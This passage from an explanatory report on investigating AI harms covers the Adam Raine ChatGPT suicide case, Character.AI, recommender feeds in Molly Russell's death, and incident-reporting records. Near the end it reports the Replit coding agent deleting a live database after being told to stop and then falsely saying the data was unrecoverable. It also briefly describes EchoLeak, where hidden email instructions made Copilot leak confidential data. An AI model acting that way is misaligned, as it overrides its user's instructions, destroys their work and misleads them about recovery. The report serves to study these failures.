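Adam's parents put the most weight on OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate content, including self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to let users with mental health problems "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The parents argue that these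 changes replaced a firm refusal with an instruction to keep talking.

The change is well documented, but its effect is less certain. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, so they may not have covered a user describing his own despair. The parents acknowledge that the later rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so many of the replies they quote would have broken both the old rules and the new ones. If the model was not following its rules, restoring a stricter one would not help unless OpenAI could also make the model follow it.

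OpenAI's explanation, published the day the parents sued, was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long, dark conversation gives it more and more text to continue in the same tone.

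Test results support this. The parents point out that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing instructions for self-harm when testers sent it single messages. In a later test with whole conversations, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-5, it scored 73.5 percent. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But a company that had seen only the first score would have been far too confident in the model.

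The parents cite these figures as evidence of poor testing, but they call OpenAI's explanation a distraction because ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. An investigator with the full transcripts and the old versions of the model could test both views. If a message gets a safe answer at the start of a new conversation but a harmful one in its original place, the earlier conversation matters, and the remedy would be protection that lasts through long conversations. If both answers are harmful, the fault lies in the rules or the training, which would call for different rules or better training in following them.

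### Warnings that reached nobody

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It rated 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the software gave a score of zero to the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations.

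If these figures are right, the software often detected danger in single messages but missed it where the context mattered most. The rising weekly count would have been a better warning than any one score. An investigator would still need OpenAI's logs to confirm that the company had these scores at the time, because they could also have come from running such software on saved messages later.

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals has a similar gap. Adam's parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, so if both counts are right, it recommended help far less often than it discussed suicide. More importantly, OpenAI's count shows only that ChatGPT advised Adam to seek help, not whether he did, just as the valve display at Three Mile Island showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Adam kept returning and describing new attempts, which was strong evidence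 that the advice was not working.

Human review of worrying conversations would be difficult at ChatGPT's scale. By August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them set off an alarm each week, staff would have 70,000 cases to review. Reviewers would read very private conversations, and a mistaken call to the police or a parent could put someone in danger. OpenAI could respond in stages, with stricter answers after the first warning signs, human review if the signs persist, and a call to someone outside the company only when the danger seems immediate.

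People also disagree about whether the chatbot should end the conversation. The parents want it to stop automatically when a user discusses suicide methods. That would cut off harmful information, but it could leave someone alone in a crisis. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended immediately showing a message that ChatGPT is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, and referring the user to a trusted person or the 988 line. ChatGPT could refuse all help with methods and keep this message on the screen, which seems safer than ending the chat or carrying on as before.

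### The added lessons and what followed

The parents' demands are already extensive, so the AcciMap adds more to OpenAI's account than to theirs.

| Lesson | Who must act | Among the parents' demands? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for minors do not depend on the terms of service | Product managers | Yes | Parental controls; age prediction |
| The system judges risk from a user's history, not from single messages | Engineers | Not specifically | Some sensitive conversations go to a more careful model |
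| Trained staff review the most serious cases and can contact someone | Safety staff | Partly, as reports to parents | Alerts to parents who have linked their accounts |
| Models pass tests with long conversations before release | Engineers | No | OpenAI now runs such tests |
| The company checks whether its referrals lead people to help | Safety staff | No | No public sign of this |
| Every chatbot company has a crisis procedure that outsiders can check | State lawmakers | Only audits of OpenAI | Laws in California and New York |

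OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let a parent link accounts with a teenager and restrict some features. Adam's parents object that the controls are optional and that a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. They also allege that the system does not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, although OpenAI's announcement described such alerts after a human review. The stronger objection is that the controls are optional, because a family that has noticed no problem has little reason to switch them on.

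Age prediction, which OpenAI began to roll out in January 2026, depends less on parents. The software estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. If ChatGPT already had Adam's age in its memory, as his parents allege, estimating it might have added little unless the estimate also changed ChatGPT's answers.

**Crisis routing** sends some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers. It addresses the conversation itself and doesn't depend on a parent being involved, but the software must recognise the danger, and the second model must continue to respond safely over many messages. OpenAI did measure this before release, but in its August 2026 test of long simulated conversations about self-harm, one new model did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that the problem had not gone away.

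**State laws** on companion chatbots came into force after Adam's death. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. It also gives minors extra protections and, from 2027, requires annual reports to the state. The duty to refer would probably have changed little for Adam, since ChatGPT was already recommending help. The reports may be more useful because they can show how often companies see such crises, though not whether anyone got help.

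It can also be unclear which rules apply to a general chatbot. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship". Adam used ChatGPT first for homework and later for company, so a law that classifies services by their advertised purpose could fail to account for the change. His parents argue that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. If they are right, older rules for therapists would apply to it.

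In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under existing law, in coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. Such cases can lead to changes for all users in a state, while a private lawsuit may end in a confidential payment.

It is too early to tell whether the new safeguards work. One of the newer lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced most of the safeguards. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. It is not clear which protections applied to his account. If the allegations are true, the failure closely resembles the one that Adam's parents describe.

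### The same factors at Character.AI

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed a close attachment to a fictional character on the company's Character.AI service. Both lawsuits describe a human-like style, long and intimate conversations with a minor, and no warning to the family. The campaign group Center for Humane Technology argues in *Litigation Case Study* that the problem must be systemic, because it appeared in both Character.AI, which was sold as entertainment, and ChatGPT, which was sold as a general tool.

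The similarity between the two complaints suggests a shared weakness, but they are not independent evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project helped to represent both families, and lawyers reuse arguments that have worked. OpenAI's statement about long conversations is better evidence, because it does not depend on how lawyers described Character.AI.

In an early ruling, the judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. The court also treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The ruling encouraged other families, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind the California court hearing the Raine case. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families,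 so no jury decided what had caused her son's death.

Character.AI had by then stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, a more drastic step than any of OpenAI's. In October 2026, Character.AI announced bankruptcy. A court order or settlement may have little effect once the company it binds has failed, but a state law also applies to any company that takes over the users.

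## The recommender feeds in the death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. In the months before, she had seen large numbers of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Both services use a *recommender system*, software that chooses which posts each person sees. Unlike Adam Raine's death, hers has an official explanation: an English coroner concluded in 2022 that online material had contributed to it. (In the UK, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123 at any hour.)

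People have connected other deaths with recommenders too. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal AI incidents and sorted them into five categories, one of which is algorithmic recommendations. That category includes several deaths in which content promoted by TikTok or Instagram allegedly influenced the victim. Most of these reports are only allegations, whereas the inquest into Molly's death questioned witnesses from Meta and Pinterest.

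### How an engagement-ranked feed works

The simplest kind of feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. An engagement-ranked feed draws on a much larger pool and repeats three steps:

1. **Predict.** A model estimates how likely the person is to respond to each available post, for example by liking it, saving it or pausing on it.
2. **Rank.** The software combines these estimates into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores first.
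3. **Learn.** The software records what the person did and uses it to improve the next predictions.

Instagram introduced this kind of ranking in 2016, the year before Molly died. Meta, Instagram's owner, says in its reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), that the ranking is meant to show people what they are likely to find most interesting.

An invented example shows how such a feed can narrow. A girl pauses on 30% of the sad posts she sees and 20% of all others. Each week, the software fills her feed in proportion to what made her pause the week before. The ratio of sad posts to other posts then grows by a factor of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 every week. If *s*₀ is the share of sad posts at the start and *s*ₙ the share after *n* weeks, then

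*s*ₙ / (1 − *s*ₙ) = 1.5ⁿ × *s*₀ / (1 − *s*₀).

If 5% of her feed is sad at the start, the share is 29% after five weeks and 75% after ten, although her tastes have not changed. If the posts also lower her mood, and a low mood makes her pause on them more often, the share rises faster. Real feeds use many more signals and usually mix in some variety, so they narrow less neatly. But a mild preference can be enough to narrow a feed without any software malfunction. The software records that she paused, but not whether the post comforted or upset her.

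### The inquest

In the last six months of her life, Molly saved, shared or liked about 16,300 Instagram posts. About one in eight of them (2,100, or more than eleven a day) related to depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded.

The court compared what Molly saw early on with what she saw in the months closer to her death on Pinterest, where people collect images on themed boards, and the material went from varied to focused on depression, self-harm and suicide. LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest 'not safe' when Molly Russell used site* (2022) reports that Pinterest also emailed her suggestions, including one headed "10 depression pins you might like".

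Judson Hoffman of Pinterest apologised and agreed that the site had not been safe in 2017, while Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, said that the posts Molly had viewed on Instagram were safe. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist, told the court that the material had probably put Molly at risk and would have made her feel more hopeless.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded on 30 September 2022 that Molly had died while suffering from "depression and the negative effects of on-line content". He explained this two weeks later in a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, which English coroners send to anyone who could help prevent similar deaths. He found that the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged her from talking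 to people who might have helped. He thought the material had likely "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

Molly's family said afterwards that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". That goes further than the coroner's conclusion, in which he blamed online content but named no company. Inquests in England cannot decide whether anyone is liable.

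### What exposure data can establish

Records of what Molly saw are not enough to establish how the feeds affected her. Depressed teenagers may look for depressing posts, so her illness could have shaped the feeds more than they worsened it. She did search for such material on Pinterest, where she kept one mostly hopeful board and another that was much bleaker. The change in her Pinterest feed fits either explanation. The Instagram figures cover only posts she responded to, and the court's published evidence includes no comparison with other girls her age.

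The objection is weaker against the emails and the other posts she had not requested. Her earlier activity probably prompted them, but the software added them to whatever she would have found on her own. The coroner also had evidence beyond the counts. 1 Crown Office Row (2021), the chambers of her family's barristers, reports that he required a psychiatrist to assess the likely effect of the material on Molly. As an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, this could support a finding that the contribution was more than minimal, which is a low threshold, but not a finding that she would have lived without the feeds.

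Experiments could measure how much dark material the ranking adds. Researchers could set up test accounts that behave identically, give half of them a ranked feed and half a chronological one, and compare what they are shown. A company could also measure harm by recommending less of this material to a random group of users and comparing their wellbeing with that of other users. That would give an average effect, which could not settle how the recommendations affected Molly.

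As in Adam's case, a design can be worth changing even if we don't know how much it contributed to the death. Hoffman himself said that the emails contained content that Pinterest "wouldn't like anyone spending a lot of time with".

### Better moderation as the remedy

Hoffman also gave the inquest a single-cause explanation: "there was content that should have been removed that was not removed." The matching fix is better moderation, in which staff and software find and delete more of the posts that break the rules. A Meta spokesperson defended the company's current service in a similar way, telling Fortune (2022) that from April to June 2022 Instagram had acted on 98.4 percent of the suicide and self-harm content it identified before anyone reported it, up from 93.8 percent two years earlier.

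This explanation is partly right. Pinterest's list of blocked search terms lacked a phrase that Molly had used, and recent searches for the phrase still brought up posts that Hoffman agreed Pinterest should have deleted. Adding the phrase to the list was necessary.

Meta's percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out harmful posts that nobody found. Suppose that users upload 1,000 harmful posts. Meta's software finds 492, users report 8, and the other 500, half of the total, stay online unnoticed. Meta's figure would still be 98.4 percent, because its software found 492 of the 500 known posts before anyone reported them.

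Much of the material would have stayed up even if moderators had enforced every rule perfectly. Lagone defended the posts as a way for people to express themselves and said they were often a "cry for help". If Meta considered the posts safe, its moderators had no reason to delete them.

Better moderation also does little about narrowing. In the invented example, if moderators deleted about nine in ten sad posts before the first week, these would make up 0.5% of the girl's feed instead of 5%. Their share would still reach 75%, just under six weeks later than before, provided that enough sad posts remained to fill the feed. Changing what the software rewards could stop the narrowing altogether.

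### Who controlled the feeds

There seems to be no published CAST or AcciMap analysis of Molly's death. The original reconstruction below follows the five steps of CAST and draws on the coroner's report, the companies' replies and accounts of the inquest. The loss is the death of a child, and the hazard is a feed that supplies a vulnerable child with concentrated material about self-harm and despair. One safety constraint is that a feed must not concentrate such material for a child. Another is that if a child does see a lot of it, somebody who can help must find out.

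| Controller | What they controlled | Feedback they had | Feedback they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molly | Her searches, likes and saves, and whom she followed | More posts like those she had responded to | Any sign that the feed was one-sided |
| Feed | Which posts and emails reached her | Her responses | Whether a post helped or hurt her |
| Ranking engineers | What the feed predicted and rewarded | Probably engagement across all users | Effects on users' health |
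| Moderators | Which posts stayed online | Users' reports and automatic detection | How many such posts one child was seeing |
| Executives | Goals, budgets and the minimum age | Probably growth and revenue | Regular measures of harm, as far as the public record shows |
| Parents | Rules at home and access to help | Her behaviour at home | What she was viewing |
| Regulator | Nothing, since no UK body oversaw feeds | None | All of the above |

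The feeds received constant feedback on engagement but none on harm, so they could work as designed and still break the first constraint. The second constraint failed too, because only the companies had a complete record of what Molly was viewing, and nobody there was looking at it on her behalf.

**The engineers** reasonably believed that people respond to what interests them. That holds for recipes and holiday photos, but not when a person responds because she is ill. OpenAI's trust in returning users failed in a similar way when people came back for praise. In 2017 the software may also not have had a record that Molly was 14, since Meta's reply indicates that Instagram did not require UK users to give their age until 2018.

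Hoffman said that the technology Pinterest had in 2022 was "just not available to us" before Molly's death. An analyst wary of hindsight bias should take that explanation seriously for images that are hard to classify, but it is less convincing for the emails. The software had put "depression" in the heading, so it already had a label for the topic. Pinterest needed a rule against promoting that topic to children, which did not require better image recognition.

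Moderators judged posts one at a time, and Lagone's defence focuses on the post's author. Deleting a cry for help may well hurt the person who wrote it, but a post can stay online without software recommending it to a depressed 14-year-old. By 2022 Meta treated the two decisions separately, with stricter guidelines for recommendations than for posts in general.

**Molly's parents and school** could not provide the missing protection. Her account was not linked to a parent's, and the coroner says she appeared healthy and was doing well at school. The deputy head, who was responsible for safeguarding, told the inquest that she had not known the extent of what Molly could see.

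It is unclear what the executives knew in 2017. Fortune reports that internal research, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen later leaked, found Instagram especially harmful to many young users. Once Meta had this research, the weakness was the lack of a way for the findings to reach the people who decided what the feed rewarded, rather than a lack of information.

### Why layers of defence fit badly

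An analyst using the Swiss cheese model could list the age limit, the blocked search terms, moderation and parental supervision as layers. The search phrase missing from the blocked terms fits well as a hole in that layer. Parental supervision fits less well because neither company had linked Molly's account to a parent's, so that layer was absent rather than faulty.

The larger problem is that the Swiss cheese model treats the hazard as something that comes from outside and passes through the defences. Here the feed assembled the hazard from individual posts, many of which might have done little harm alone. No layer measured the total, and the hazard didn't break through at any single moment. The feed also adapted to Molly. The holes in the model open and close regardless of who could be harmed, but a ranked feed selects the posts a user is most likely to respond to from those that moderators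 have left online.

### Two studies of recommender harms

Two master's theses from Delft University of Technology, both supervised by Roel Dobbe, come closest to a published analysis of this kind. Both use STPA, which is related to CAST but is used to find hazards before an accident happens, and neither examines a particular death.

Zanon Brenck (2025), in *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram*, studied false information about mental health in Brazil. In the thesis's control structure, one algorithm controls whether a post stays up and another controls who sees it. The second rewards engagement and cannot distinguish sound advice from harmful advice. A wider diagram shows no direct link between Instagram and Brazil's health authorities, a gap much like the missing regulator in Molly's case. Zanon Brenck interviewed ten people and proposed four changes, including a mechanism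 to break up one-sided feeds and a filter that users control. The more detailed analysis leaves out Instagram's senior managers, so it explains little about why the company rewards engagement.

Tran (2025), in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, does include them. Tran interviewed 12 students in Vietnam about using TikTok and identified 17 unsafe control actions, such as notifications that draw people back and time limits that are easy to dismiss. Tran traces the first 15 to the last two, in which developers rely on engagement figures to choose data and shape features because their leaders value those figures. Tran recommends that the government consider requiring measures of users' wellbeing, such as a drop in late-night use, which could be a sign of better sleep. The account of TikTok's internal workings relies on published literature and job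 advertisements, so the links between leaders, developers and features are plausible but unconfirmed.

Tran also found the method poorly suited to harm that builds slowly. STAMP defines a hazard by the accident it could lead to, but people don't lose the ability to concentrate at a single moment. Three of the four standard categories of cause mainly concern malfunctioning parts, and TikTok's parts worked as its developers intended. Tran therefore treated each impulsive use of the app as the hazard.

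An analyst of Molly's case has a similar problem, because nobody has defined when a feed becomes unsafe. The coroner's "binge periods" suggest a limit on how many such posts a child sees in a day. A limit would make the constraint testable, but a company could adjust its feed to stay just below it, and the feed might still be unsafe. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the greater the risk that people mistake passing it for being safe.

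### The coroner's concerns and the companies' replies

Walker's report already goes well beyond moderation, so it is the harder comparison for the CAST reconstruction. It raises six concerns:

- The platforms did not separate children from adults.
- They did not verify age when people signed up.
- They did not match content to age.
- They used algorithms to provide content together with adverts.
- Parents could not see or control what a child viewed.
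- Parents could not link a child's account to their own for monitoring.

He also recommended that the government consider new laws and an independent regulator. Five of the six concerns are about age or parents. Only one mentions algorithms, and it does not specify what should change, although the binge periods were central to his findings.

In its December 2022 reply, Meta defended ranking as "almost ubiquitous on the modern internet". It described a notification that suggests another topic to teenagers who dwell on one for too long, and a setting that reduces sensitive recommendations. New users under 16 start with the strictest version of this setting, while teenagers who already had accounts only get a prompt to choose it. People can also switch to a feed without ranking. Most of these measures depend on the teenager to act, which is hard for someone whose illness draws her to the material.

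In its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest promised five actions by the end of 2023. The most relevant is to limit depressive content for teenagers, for example by no longer offering "more like this" after a teenager views such a post. This would interrupt the loop in which responding to one post leads to more of the same. Pinterest also promised to have an outside company test its moderation.

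Molly's father, Ian Russell, found the replies disappointing. In LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'*, he says he found material on Instagram that December "very similar to the content Molly had seen in 2017".

### The added lessons and British law

The culture secretary, Donelan (2022), replied for the government and cited the case as a reason to hold platforms to account. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023 and gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, the power to enforce it. The Act's main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, together with Ofcom's codes of practice, which describe how companies can comply. In the table, "documented" and "inferred" mean the same as in the Cruise case.

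| Lesson | In the coroner's report? | In the companies' replies? | In the Act or Ofcom's codes? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers keep posts about self-harm and despair out of children's recommendations, even if the posts stay online | Only as a general concern about algorithms | Pinterest planned this for depressive posts; Meta did so in part | Yes for self-harm and suicide; less prominence for depressive posts | Documented |
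| The software adds up how much of this material each child sees and changes the feed if the total climbs | No | Meta only suggests another topic | No set limit | Documented |
| Executives see a measure of harm beside engagement before they approve a change to ranking | No | No | In part, through risk assessments before major changes | Inferred |
| Parents get a warning if a child's feed turns dark | It asks for access to everything a child views | Meta shows parents time spent and accounts followed, not posts | No | Inferred |
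| A regulator can examine how feeds treat children | Yes | Both companies expressed support for regulation | Yes | Documented |

Unlike the moderation account and most of the coroner's list, the codes address recommendations directly. They require a service whose feed carries a significant risk to keep suicide and self-harm content out of its recommendations to children, and to have a reliable way to tell who is a child. Pinterest pointed out in its reply that teenagers would keep getting around age checks until the technology improved, so the protection depends on how well those checks work.

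CAST's main additions are the second and third lessons. A rule about types of post still requires software to classify each one correctly, and a feed could fill with sad posts that each fall just short of the definition. Counting the sad posts in a feed would catch some of these cases. A measure of harm could reveal problems that nobody has thought to define, but it is harder to design because surveys miss people who do not answer, and a drop in usage can mean that teenagers feel better or have moved to another app.

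The lesson about parents involves a conflict between monitoring and privacy that the coroner's report does not discuss. Meta's reply quotes guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that constant monitoring can harm a child's sense of privacy. A teenager who knows that her parents can read everything may also get better at hiding her activity. A warning about a marked change would give parents less information than full access, but it would come when they need it and leave the rest private. It is impossible to know whether such a warning would have helped Molly.

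### The Los Angeles verdict

American lawyers have also focused on recommender design, but for a legal reason. Section 230, a federal law, protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so a lawsuit over harmful posts is likely to fail. In a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman called Kaley therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which automatically starts the next video. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had made her mental health worse.

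In March the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

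The jury's finding supports the view that a company can cause harm through design, even if other people wrote every post. It offers less support for any one of the lessons above. Autoplay keeps people watching but does not choose the subject, and damages do not oblige a company to change its ranking. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, so the financial pressure could grow well beyond $6 million. Companies might respond by measuring harm and reducing it, or they might measure less, since internal research can become evidence against them, as the documents Haugen leaked showed. A legal duty to assess risks, like the one in the British Act, makes it harder to measure less.

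## What records an investigator needs and who can obtain them

Several of the reconstructions above leave open a question that a company could probably answer from its own files, such as who at OpenAI approved the April 2025 update, or what Cruise had tested before it let cars pull over after hitting someone. After a plane crash, investigators can read the flight recorders, and the airline has to report the accident. Software can log every step, so AI systems can leave even more detailed records. But the company that runs the system usually decides how long to keep the log and who may read it.

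### Causes inferred from the news

The AI Incident Database depends on news articles and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs or design documents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a procedure for inferring technical causes from this material. An annotator first notes what the AI system was for, which the articles nearly always mention. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with that purpose, along with experts' knowledge, to judge what technology this one probably used and how it probably failed. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

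By late 2022 annotators had covered 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database, and had marked 51 percent of their labels as only "potential". The causes were probably less certain than that, because the figure includes easier labels such as the system's purpose. If the annotators were sure of every system's purpose, about 61 percent of their other labels were uncertain. Annotators who use earlier cases as a guide and have blamed biased data for several chatbot incidents are also more likely to blame it for the next one, whether or not it fits.

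The labels are also coarse. Annotators attributed offensive remarks by Luda, a Korean chatbot, to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that its data were unrepresentative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that with fuller records, an investigator could check more specific causes, such as the instructions a developer gave to the people who rated a chatbot's answers. The scheme included only technical causes, so annotators could not use it to record a rushed launch or a missing regulator as a cause.

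The database now hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. It is still useful for spotting patterns, as Walsh and Schulker did in their review of 100 incidents. Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the number of harmful incidents has surged in recent years, though a collection built from the news also grows when journalists report more of them.

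### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* takes the opposite route, starting from the possible causes and working out which record would test each one. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or a database. The framework sorts the causes of its failures into three groups:

- System factors come from development and stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, training methods and system prompt, and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
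- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as people do.

Cognitive errors can happen at four stages. Suppose a company asks an agent to add payments to its website. The agent might overlook payment code that already exists (observation), miss that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles failed payments (execution).

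| Record | What it includes | Factors it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the activity log | System prompt | System |
| Inputs in the activity log | User's requests, web pages, emails | Contextual |
| Reasoning and actions in the activity log | What the model wrote while working, and what it then did | All three |
| System documentation | Training methods, design, log of changes | System |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors | Contextual |
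| Access to the same model with the same settings | A way to run the incident again | All three |

The model's written reasoning can contain the false assumption that led to the harm, but it does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator should therefore treat it as a lead and test it by rerunning the incident. That requires the exact version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

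The records also have to survive until somebody asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Thirty days may be enough for a deleted database, which people notice at once, but it would not have been enough for the hospital algorithm, whose bias researchers found in data several years old. The framework recommends keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer from the start where agents handle money or other people's accounts. Longer storage puts users' privacy at risk, and users can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

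Even complete logs would leave much of an AcciMap empty. None of the records in the three groups would reveal a company's targets, its budget or the person who approves a release. Sidhu and colleagues call the missing material organisational context: approval and escalation routes, documented safeguards, oversight arrangements, and the reasons for changes after launch. In the case of ChatGPT's flattery, the logs could have shown which answers users liked, but they would probably not have shown why OpenAI gave those reactions more weight than its testers' doubts.

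### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with it. Lemkin wrote on social media that he had told the agent to make no more changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The table applies the three groups of causes to this incident.

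| Hypothesis | Group | Does the public record settle it? | Record still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had the power to delete live data | Contextual | Yes, since it did so | None |
| The instruction to stop was unclear | Contextual | Partly, through Lemkin's posts | All of his messages in order |
| The instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from | System | No | Scaffolding logs |
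| The agent misread a result from the database | Cognitive | No | Its reasoning and the database's replies at that moment |
| Training had favoured finishing a task over obeying a stop | System | No | Training documentation |

The agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked", but this explanation is weak evidence because a language model asked to account for a mistake produces a plausible account from the conversation so far. An investigator needs what the agent wrote before the deletion.

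Separating the databases was the right first fix, because it protects live data whichever of the last three hypotheses is true. But an agent that ignores an instruction to stop could also send emails or delete files, and separate databases don't prevent that. Only Replit, and perhaps the supplier of the underlying model, could find out whether the agent also needed a different repair.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is similarly unable to complete its analysis of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public notices do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway. Marking the source of each text more clearly would help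 in the first case but probably not in the second.

### What reporting schemes ask about cause

Laws that require companies to report incidents could bring some of these records out. Their forms differ in how much they ask about causes.

| Scheme | Questions about cause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's template | "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?"; definite root causes can wait for a final report | Depends on the kind of AI, as explained below |
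| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (third draft) | The chain of events, and a root cause analysis covering the harmful outputs and what contributed to them | Companies choose whether to sign the final code |
| OECD's criteria | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures in data, model or system | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | None specifically; the law asks for a short description of the incident | In force since January 2026 |

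The Commission's second question invites a single answer. The OECD's criteria are closer to a multi-causal analysis, since they treat contributing factors as a separate category and list several kinds. But as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, neither scheme directly covers management decisions. They propose naming possible factors on the form, including governance failures, and having reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. They would also link a first report to later ones, because a company learns the causes gradually.

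Such follow-up is necessary because the deadlines for first reports are short. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In that time, a company can describe what happened, but it is unlikely to have interviewed everyone who shaped the system. If regulators never ask for a fuller report, the company's first explanation becomes the official one.

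Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone yet. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's health or jobs. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

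SB 53 is in force but covers only four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model, if it leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. None of the six cases clearly fits. The EU's definition is wider in that it includes deaths an AI system causes indirectly, but it leaves out near misses. An agent that deletes a database that the owner later recovers in full would probably fall outside both.

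### Who can compel evidence

A reporting form gives investigators only the information the company writes on it. To get more, they need the company's cooperation or legal power over it. A company that cooperates can still set the limits of the investigation, as Cruise did with the two reports it commissioned.

Courts can order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over documents. Internal messages often reach the public this way, but a judge may seal the records, as with Adam Raine's chats, and a settlement can end the process before a trial. English coroners can also require evidence. At Molly Russell's inquest, witnesses from Meta and Pinterest were asked questions that her family could not have forced the companies to answer. Both kinds of inquiry usually begin with one person's injury or death, so they are poorly suited to examining a fault that affects thousands of people slightly.

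A regulator can ask about a whole fleet. In December 2025 NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to the robotaxi company Waymo after one of its cars had driven around a stopped school bus. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), contains 12 requests and comes close to a list of what a CAST analyst would want:

- video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, with the paths that the software planned and predicted
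- recordings of any part that remote assistants played
- every relevant software change since March 2020, with the reasons for it
- Waymo's own account of the "causal and contributing factors" in each incident
- the procedure for taking cars off the road, and the way Waymo designs the remote assistants' screens

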